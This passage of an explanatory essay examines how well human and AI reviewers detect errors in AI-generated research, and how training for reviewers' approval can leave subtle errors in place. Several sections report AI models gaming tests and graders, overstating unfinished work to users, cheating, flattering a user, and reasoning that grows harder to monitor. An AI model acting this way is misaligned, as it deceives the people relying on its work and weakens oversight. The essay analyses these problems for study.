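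The eleven systems in the final results missed partly different errors, so together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the details of a paper's preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about them.

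A reviewer can compare a wrong number with other numbers, but noticing a missing statement requires knowing what a complete paper would contain. The reviewer also can't tell whether someone deleted the statement or the researchers never did the work, and only the second would be a fault in the study. Many of Litvak's deletions would not count as serious errors by themselves, since restoring the text doesn't change the conclusion. They matter because the same gap could hide a serious error, as when Fujimura's agent omitted planned conditions with different results from its abstract.

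People have the same difficulty, at least with short texts. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI-written explanation each, justifying a moral judgment about a pictured scene. The researchers had altered most of the explanations. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the unaltered explanations, so some of that 39% was probably guesswork. Excluding people who answered quickly barely changed the detection rates.

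Six AI models given the same material caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 30% to 68% of the omissions. The wording of the question mattered a lot for omissions but very little for the other errors. Models caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question and 79% when the question listed the possible types of error, with no increase in false alarms. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90%, but the false alarm rate rose from 20% to 50%. Checklists could help reviewers of research in the same way, though moral judgments are very different from scientific papers, which Park and colleagues did not test.

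The style of the explanations also affected the human readers, who reported errors in 50% of all the hedged explanations and 41% of all the confident ones.

### What human reviewers catch

Three trials at medical journals measured how many planted errors human reviewers find. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors. More than two-thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

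In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers with nine major errors each, and trained some of them after the first paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training had only a small effect. The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of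 the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Human reviewers in these trials therefore found between a quarter and a third of the major errors. The share of papers caught would be higher, because under d, a paper counts as caught once a reviewer finds one serious error in it. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a manuscript also has little reason to list its other faults.

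These results and the 71% for Litvak's best AI system don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good, because the errors, papers and output were all different. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. The worst system made 125. The test counts an error as caught if it appears in a list of 51 comments, but in practice an editor or author still has to recognize it as the one that matters.

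### Why planted errors may not resemble natural ones

The person who plants the errors partly determines the detection rate. Litvak's first batch would have produced a rate close to 100%, and a slightly harder final batch would have produced one below 71%. Natural errors, unlike planted ones, remain after an author has checked the draft and removed the mistakes that were easy for that author to see. Dong's 110 programs had been filtered in a similar way, because they had already passed the visible tests. This may partly explain the low catch rate of 10.7% in one reading, although the auditor's strict rule for blocking also reduced it.

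Planted errors are also more likely to contradict something else in the paper. Someone who changes a number in the abstract usually leaves the old one in the results table, so a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two. A bug in the code, by contrast, produces a wrong number that appears everywhere. Dong tested both situations with a program that traced every reported number back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed with the underlying files, but none of the 25 in which the result was wrong in the same way throughout. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, so consistent errors can be detected, but a reviewer has to ask whether the result makes sense because comparing the numbers won't reveal them.

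The mix of errors may also be unrealistic. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the categories of a checklist because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Park and colleagues studied unaltered AI output and found that omitted steps were the most common fault in the models' explanations and the hardest to notice. With equal numbers of omissions, contradictions and inventions, the human readers in that study would catch 58% of errors. If 80% of the errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly, equally careful readers would catch 45%.

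Error detection can be much less accurate on real material than on material written for testing. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to find methodological mistakes in scientific code. Its accuracy was 97.7% on files written to test it and 62% on code from published papers. Real code uses more varied patterns and library-specific idioms than test files do, and accuracy fell this far even though the test on real code excluded files that were only fragments of a program. The 62% figure is based only on the mistakes the tool reported, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

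This does not prove that natural errors are always harder to find. Real papers also contain careless slips that nobody would bother to plant, and some planted errors are trivial. The subtle "general" errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* include typos, which reviewers might reasonably ignore and which would not change any conclusion. The detection rate for planted errors is reliable for comparing reviewers who see the same errors, but much less reliable for estimating how many real errors they catch. This is a problem for anyone who uses planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain.

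### When a computer has checked the proof

A proof assistant such as Lean detects invalid steps in a proof regardless of the reviewer's skill. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader can skip the steps and concentrate on the definitions and the final statement.

OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow fills a 166-page report, and Lean has confirmed that the proof is valid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that readers still have to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim. They also note that the theorem concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without one. A specialist would see the difference from a single term in the equations, but someone from another field could think the result covers both versions, even knowing that the proof is valid.

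The trivially true statement from kinetic theory was harder to detect, because a reader had to work out which functions satisfied the definition. Lean would have accepted its proof every time it was run.

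## Whether abler models make errors that are harder to catch

How easily an error can be caught depends on the evidence, the reviewer and the time available, but it may also depend on which model made the error. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested this directly by having each of 15 language models check answers written by all 15, including its own.

### One reviewer, fifteen authors

The test used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 problems in reading, logic and science, all with known answers. Each author model answered every question 64 times. A reviewer model received a question and one answer with its working, but not the correct answer. It wrote an explanation and then a verdict of correct or incorrect.

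Reviewer models caught a much smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The trend appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every reviewer. It held when the team repeated the test with a much larger model, with two models that reason at length before judging, and with different instructions.

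Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the weak model's errors and 83% of the strong model's. The strong model would therefore leave fewer undetected errors only if it made less than 39% (32/83) as many errors as the weak one. If the weak model got 40% of its answers wrong, the strong model would have to get fewer than 15.4% wrong.

These detection rates come only from problems on which all 15 authors gave at least one wrong answer. This makes the comparison fair, since the strong model's errors can't be harder to catch merely because it fails on harder problems. But ordinary users would see different rates, because the selection drops every problem that the strong model always solves, along with the weak model's errors on those problems. Each remaining problem also counts equally for each author, whether that author got it wrong once or 60 times in 64 attempts. The 39% figure shows how large the effect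 could be, but it isn't a reliable threshold for choosing between these two models.

Part of the fall may reflect leniency. As the authors improved, the reviewers also accepted more of the correct answers, including nearly all of those from the strongest authors. A more lenient reviewer catches fewer errors even if it is no worse at telling right from wrong. Newer tests also show reviewers leaning toward acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small reviewers' mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers. Stricter instructions might correct this leniency.

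The choice of models may also exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Llama does not. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which checking was particularly effective when the models came from different families. Related models may miss the same errors, but that can't explain the whole trend, since it also appeared with reviewers from other families.

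### The stronger model stays ahead after review

A stronger model can still be the better choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In the Gemma comparison described earlier, review by GPT-4o removed three-quarters of the larger model's lead over the smaller one, but the larger model's accepted answers were still more accurate.

That result comes from 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Across all the problems in each subject, review usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger author, so the Gemma pair is unusual.

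These comparisons measure accuracy among accepted answers, or 1 − r, which doesn't determine u. Reviewers accept more of a stronger model's answers, so u can rise even when r falls.

Review can also make up for a weaker author. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B, a small model, was correct 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers, while GPT-4o alone scored 95.2%. A laboratory choosing an author model should therefore compare the candidates' output after review.

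### Newer models and harder proofs

All the models in the main test are old by the standards of late 2026, and the questions are very different from research papers. An answer counted as correct if its final result was right, even if the reasoning was faulty. The reviewers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which is rarely possible with a paper that reports months of experiments.

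*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models and longer arguments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended response. After unsuitable responses were discarded, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the steps and marked 780 of them wrong. The models made these mistakes naturally, so the test avoids the problems with planted errors.

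Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest author, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch, which agrees with the earlier result. The other two models don't fit that result, because GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. Both GPT-5 and Gemini itself had their lowest detection rates on Gemini's work. Ability alone is therefore not enough to predict how detectable a model's errors are, though a test with three authors can't show whether Gemini is a rare exception.

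The detection rates in this test are shares of wrong steps, not of wrong solutions. The graders marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so one early mistake could produce a long run of wrong steps. A model that makes mistakes early in its solutions may therefore give reviewers more chances to notice that something is wrong.

One of Gemini's mistakes shows what a hard-to-catch error can look like. Gemini stated a general claim about polynomials but proved it only at a single point. The human graders noticed that two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open reviewer, passed the step without mentioning the gap.

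Pandit and colleagues also had each model check its own solutions. The models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the team took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would score the same at checking as at solving, because it would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. A higher checking score shows only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

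*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested GPT, Grok and Gemini models as both authors and reviewers, using false claims that the researchers had induced. When answers adopted these claims, reviewers caught between 78% and 91% of them in all nine pairings. For any one reviewer, the rate varied by no more than 8 percentage points between authors, so an induced falsehood did not become much harder to detect when a different model repeated it. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the author models made their own errors. The two results would be consistent if detection depends more on the nature of the errors than on how well a model writes. However, *Eval-Pair Matrix* did not include a range of weak and strong authors like the one in the 2025 study, so it is not a replication with current models.

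These comparisons hold the reviewer fixed, but reviewers improve too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed more errors in mathematical proofs than leading models did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

Evidence from a more recent model concerns misbehavior in coding rather than mistakes in papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of employees using the model for coding. Judges read the model's written reasoning and flagged misbehavior, such as using privileged access without clear approval. Astra received about 53% fewer high-severity flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, because the model was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information.

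Flags count only the misbehavior that the judges caught. A 53% drop in flags would mean 53% less misbehavior if the judges caught the same share as before, but only 6% less if they caught half that share. The actual change in detection is unknown, since the evidence for weaker monitoring comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade it. Other tests suggest that behavior really improved. In simulated workplaces, the share of tasks with an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. Those figures are from before OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for approval.

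### When the mix of errors changes

Detection rates can fall simply because better models stop making errors that are easy to catch, as in the flat case described earlier. Zhou and colleagues used another model to check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors (contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers). Stronger models made fewer of these errors, and their wrong answers more often followed consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case.

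Llama-3.1-8B made a typical surface error when asked for the probability that two numbers chosen at random from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. The reviewer could reject this answer because it contradicted itself. If the model had left out the case from the start, its working could have been consistent and the answer still wrong.

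When surface errors become a smaller share of all errors, reviewers can catch a smaller percentage of errors overall and still miss fewer of them. Suppose 100 papers contain 30 surface errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 deep errors, of which they catch 10%. If a better author model reduces these to 3 surface errors and 8 deep ones, and reviewers catch each kind at the same rate as before, the overall detection rate falls from about 74% to 33%, while the expected number of undetected errors falls from 10.5 to about 7.4.

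| | Errors before | Missed before | Errors after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 30 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Deep errors | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 40 | 10.5 | 11 | 7.35 |

The overall detection rate falls from 74% to 33%, although neither kind of error has become harder to detect, because a larger share of the remaining errors are of the kind that is harder to catch. The number of undetected errors still falls, from 10.5 to 7.35.

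In general, the undetected error rate is the sum over all kinds of error:

u = e₁(1 − d₁) + e₂(1 − d₂) + …

If every kind of error becomes rarer (every e falls) and stays as easy to catch (every d is unchanged), every term in this sum falls. The undetected error rate u then falls too, even if the mix of errors changes. For u to rise, some kind of error must become more common or harder to catch. Training models on reviewers' approval, for example, could make errors harder to catch.

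In the example, the 3 remaining surface errors contribute almost nothing to u, so whether u rises depends on the deep errors. With more than 11.5 deep errors instead of 8, u would exceed its original 10.5%. Making the deep errors harder to catch would have less effect, because reviewers already miss nearly all of them. Even if they caught none of the 8, u would be only 8.15%.

This calculation assumes that each paper has at most one error. If a paper has both a surface error and a deep one, catching the surface error can expose the paper as flawed. Suppose that, in the original batch, 20 papers have only a surface error, 10 have only a deep error and 10 have both. If reviewers catch each error independently, they miss about 10.5 flawed papers. Suppose a better author model then avoids all the surface errors but leaves the deep ones unchanged. The raw error rate falls from 40% to 20%, but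 reviewers now miss 18 flawed papers, because 10 papers no longer have the surface error that would probably have exposed them. This is consistent with the rule above, because papers with only a deep error have become more common.

How much this matters to readers depends on what happens after review. If editors reject flagged papers, the surface errors had been keeping most of those 10 papers out of the literature. But if authors fix only the error a reviewer pointed out, the papers would have appeared in print with their deep errors anyway.

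The surface-error analysis is evidence that the mix of errors changed, but it doesn't show that this explains the whole drop in detection, because it measures how often authors made surface errors, not how often reviewers caught each kind. With the detection rates in the example, surface errors would have to fall from about 68% of the weak model's errors to 8% of the strong model's to produce the observed drop in detection from 68% to 17%. If their share fell by less, detection would also have to have fallen for at least one of the two kinds of error.

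Deep errors themselves vary in how hard they are to catch. If a model stops making the more obvious ones, the average deep error becomes harder to catch even though no individual error has changed. A finer classification would count this as another change in the mix of errors.

Programming provides some evidence that shallow and deep errors can both become rarer while deep ones remain prominent. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) asked models to explain how they would solve a competitive programming problem before writing the code. The leading models produced correct plans more often, but the wrong algorithm remained the most common fault across many models. Cleaner code can't fix a wrong algorithm, although test cases may reveal it more easily than a reader could find a comparable fault in a paper.

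### Better models get harder work

Error rates can fall on a fixed test while staying level or rising in actual use, because people give better models harder tasks. In the results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 97.6% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from Sol's 18.1%. Yet a user who moved from the mathematics problems with Sol to the professional tasks with Astra would see the failure rate rise from 17% to about 59%.

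Even tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on one that used flaws from the previous three months, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI built the newer version because the models' exposure to older flaws might have affected their results. A laboratory that relied on the older test would greatly underestimate how often the models fail on new problems.

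Harder work can also raise u. Suppose a laboratory gives an old model mostly routine studies, then gives a new model mostly ambitious ones. The old model makes a serious error in 20% of routine studies and 60% of ambitious ones. The new model improves these rates to 5% and 30%. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in routine studies and 40% of those in ambitious studies throughout. The results for 100 studies are:

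| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine studies | 90 | 20 |
| Errors in routine studies | 18 | 1 |
| Ambitious studies | 10 | 80 |
| Errors in ambitious studies | 6 | 24 |
| Raw error rate, e | 24% | 25% |
| Detection rate, d | 70% | 42% |
| Caught error rate, e × d | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Undetected error rate, u | 7.2% | 14.6% |

The new model is better at both kinds of work, and reviewers check each kind as well as they did before. The undetected error rate still doubles, because there are now four times as many errors in ambitious studies. Reviewers find fewer errors overall, so the research appears to have improved. It has improved in one respect, since the laboratory now gets 56 sound ambitious studies instead of 4.

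The difficulty of a question can also affect how well reviewers catch errors. Most reviewers in the 2025 study showed no clear change in error detection as the questions got harder, but the two models that reasoned at length caught more errors on easier questions. Their results may be a better guide to current reviewers, since leading models now reason at length.

Harder questions also caused more false alarms. In one case, GPT-4o reviewed a correct solution to a probability puzzle, worked out a wrong answer and rejected the solution because the two answers differed. On a set of hard questions, Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the reviewer's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct one. As research becomes more difficult, a reviewer's flag may therefore be weaker evidence that a paper is wrong.

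Impossible tasks are the extreme case, because a model can only respond honestly by reporting failure. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues cited developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They took these figures as evidence that such behavior gets worse on harder tasks.

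These figures are already dated. For its September system card, OpenAI selected the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. On separate coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI warns that such a narrow test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Still, the results show that difficult tasks don't inevitably make newer models cheat more.

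Astra solved only 1.3% of those hacking problems, so it failed at almost all of them without taking the forbidden shortcut. A failure that the model reports is not an undetected error. The value of u depends on how often a model that can't do the work presents a wrong result as sound, and newer models do not always do this less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But when answering factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

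## What happens when research is selected for reviewers' approval

Training can also change the mix of errors. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This favors correct work if the grader knows the right answers, but if the grader is a reviewer who sees only the finished paper, it favors whatever that reviewer accepts.

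Suppose an author model writes a batch of drafts, some with errors. Reviewers reject most of the drafts with errors they can see and accept the rest. Training then makes the model more likely to write drafts like the accepted ones. The next batch contains fewer of the errors that reviewers notice, but training has rewarded the errors they missed along with the sound work. This can happen without the model knowing that a draft is wrong or intending to fool anyone. Bowkis and colleagues call this "optimisation pressure" and expect it in automated safety research.

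A laboratory can also select for approval without training a model, by generating several drafts and submitting the one an AI reviewer scores highest. That draft may contain more invented figures than the others, as in the Jr. AI Scientist case.

### Three rounds of selection

Suppose that 50% of drafts are sound, 40% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a subtle one. Reviewers reject 90% of the obvious flaws, 10% of the subtle ones and no sound work. From 100 drafts they accept 50 sound ones, 4 with obvious flaws and 9 with subtle flaws, 63 in all. If the next batch has the same mix as those 63, then 79.4% of it is sound (50/63) and 20.6% is flawed. Repeating the process gives:

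| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts | 50% | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| Obvious flaws | 40% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Subtle flaws | 10% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| Raw error rate, e | 50% | 20.6% | 14.5% |
| Detection rate, d | 74% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Caught error rate, e × d | 37% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Undetected error rate, u | 13% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

Caught errors fall by about 95%, while undetected errors hardly change. Subtle flaws become more common in round 2 because sound and subtly flawed drafts replace most of the obviously flawed ones. They then decline slowly, since reviewers still reject a tenth of the subtly flawed drafts each round. The undetected error rate takes until round 10 to fall to half its original level, when reviewers find an error in fewer than 1% of papers.

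Readers of accepted papers still benefit. If editors reject every flagged paper, the error rate among accepted papers, r, falls from 20.6% to 14.5% to 12.8%.

The example assumes that training copies the accepted mix exactly, and that the tasks, the reviewers and the detectability of each flaw stay the same. A model might instead learn from accepted papers how to do better research in general, and then subtle flaws would disappear faster. It might also learn to write flawed papers that look better. If training turned half of the remaining obvious flaws into subtle ones before round 2, u in that round would be 16.0% instead of 13.5%.

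The outcome depends heavily on how often someone catches the subtle flaws before training rewards them. In one variation, reviewers catch half of them. In another, reviewers are no better than before, but an independent check establishes the truth about half of the accepted drafts, and developers train only on accepted drafts that the check has not shown to be wrong. The errors that reviewers miss are then:

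| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never catch subtle flaws | 14% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| Reviewers catch 10% of them (the original example) | 13% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Reviewers catch 10%, and half of accepted drafts get an independent check | 13% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Reviewers catch 50% | 9% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

### The 2024 experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder for people to catch. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

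The experiment used two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write their own tests and run the code.

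For the questions, the team tried a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbot answers, and one built for the task. True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose, and evaluators accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
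| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that true accuracy with the general reward fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to 50%. If the acceptance rates in the table held for all wrong answers, u rose from about 22% to 35%.

The acceptance rates come from tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

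The programming results show how selection can produce this. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test the evaluators tried. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to reject, partly because its code was clearer.

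As a control, the team rewarded true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under approval-based rewards.

### The dispute over the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. Because the author model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models could not recognize it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

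They reran the setting with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer author model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so the rerun does not show how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers.

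A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many companies also cut long texts to save computing power. They add that withholding the passage from the reward model simulated human raters who have no time to check a long source. The critics found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

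The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. But the two runs together support the general mechanism, since training on approval improved accuracy only when the grader had the evidence to tell right from wrong. Reviewers who see only a manuscript often lack that evidence, so rewarding their approval would do little to discourage faults such as selective reporting.

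### Training against AI judges

AI judges increasingly provide the reward, and they have biases of their own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers preferences for features such as length or flattery. A point of bias raises the score as much as a point of quality, so training increases whichever is easier to increase.

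In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a model to win approval from a judge that had no access to the right answers. The judge's approval rate rose to 74 percentage points above the model's true accuracy, which stayed at about 20%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers that had exploited the original judge. No such gap appeared when the researchers rewarded matches with the known answer instead. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right.

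An AI judge can also reward an answer for information the answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer health questions, with an AI judge grading its answers against a checklist. The model's reward rose while a panel of stronger judges found that its answers satisfied less of the checklist. The first judge had been giving credit for information that was missing from the answers.

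Selection can even teach models not to admit ignorance. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its default setting, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Answering therefore earned 0.7 to 0.8 points on average, more than "I don't know" did, so the models learned to answer everything. The researchers had to make the judge stricter.

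*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automatic optimizer raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% without really improving the system, by imitating wording that the LLM judge favored. Nobody had directed the optimizer to this weakness. The researchers also struggled to bring another judge, which graded code, closer to expert ratings of 54 software projects. Four rounds of rewriting its grading criteria did not help, and the only gain came from changing the order in which it generated the parts of its assessment.

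### Training for work that is easier to check

Developers can also reward work for being checkable. In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions for a weaker verifier model to judge. Sometimes the prover must write a correct solution, and sometimes a convincing wrong one. The verifier trains on both kinds with the right answers available, so it becomes harder to fool over several rounds. The prover then has to write correct solutions that the verifier can reliably tell apart from the wrong ones. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to school mathematics in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

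However, the method reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, note that Kirchner's model solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. They avoided this loss by using two models: a solver that learned to get the right answer, and a translator that learned to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was 57.0% accurate alone and 56.9% accurate after translation, while their version of the older method was 22.3% accurate.

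The translator is supposed to preserve wrong answers as well as right ones, so it can reduce undetected errors only by raising d. Kim and Lee did not test whether people caught more errors in the translated solutions. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, which new research rarely has.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how models oversold their work in everyday use. Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left large or hard-to-check tasks incomplete and presented them as done. In a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. In another task, building a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, the AI put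 the answer to an intermediate step into the question itself, then displayed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. When Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

Separate AI reviewers helped, but after reading the write-ups they sometimes believed that work had succeeded when it hadn't. Runs in which agents cheated could get better ratings despite accomplishing less. Greenblatt also found that reviewers judged a project somewhat less accurately if its agents had already been using regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. This could be an effect of selection for reviewers' approval within a single project.

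Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, and doubts that the models are deliberately sabotaging the work. A commenter on the forum version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* explains that if a grader can't distinguish real success from apparent success, both earn the same reward, and apparent success is usually easier to achieve.

Another comment there quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a theoretical paper with Claude. Schwartz had asked for a plot with an uncertainty band based on three sources. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked great, and when Schwartz asked Claude to check for mistakes, it found none.

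Greenblatt's account is one heavy user's experience with models that newer ones have replaced, on tasks near the limit of what those models could do. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. But agents also overstated their work in later measurements. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the unread files. Runs with such reports were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file.

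*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page still requested only 100 results, so a user who trusted the report could have believed an incomplete list was complete.

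### Whether commercial incentives will fix it

AI companies have a reason to fix sloppy work, since customers don't want to pay for it. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced or no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. That forecast was for tasks as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the old ones.

Companies respond to faults that people notice. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of these behaviors when it released Opus 4.7 soon afterwards. In summer 2026, the evaluation group METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. By September, OpenAI's own tests showed that Sol's successor, Astra, cheated and misreported much less.

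Approval from users can also create the fault. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When one user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Chandna and colleagues attribute misleading behavior in deployed systems to training on feedback from users, which differs from feedback from paid annotators. The flattery became a news story because it was easy to recognize. A subtle mistake in a data analysis could please a user just as much without attracting attention.

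Some errors that reviewers miss show up later, when a forecast turns out wrong, a program fails in use, or a drug doesn't work. Customers can complain about these results even if they never find the underlying mistake, which gives developers an incentive to reduce some errors that peer review doesn't catch. But developers don't have this incentive for errors that never have a visible consequence, or that nobody traces to the model.

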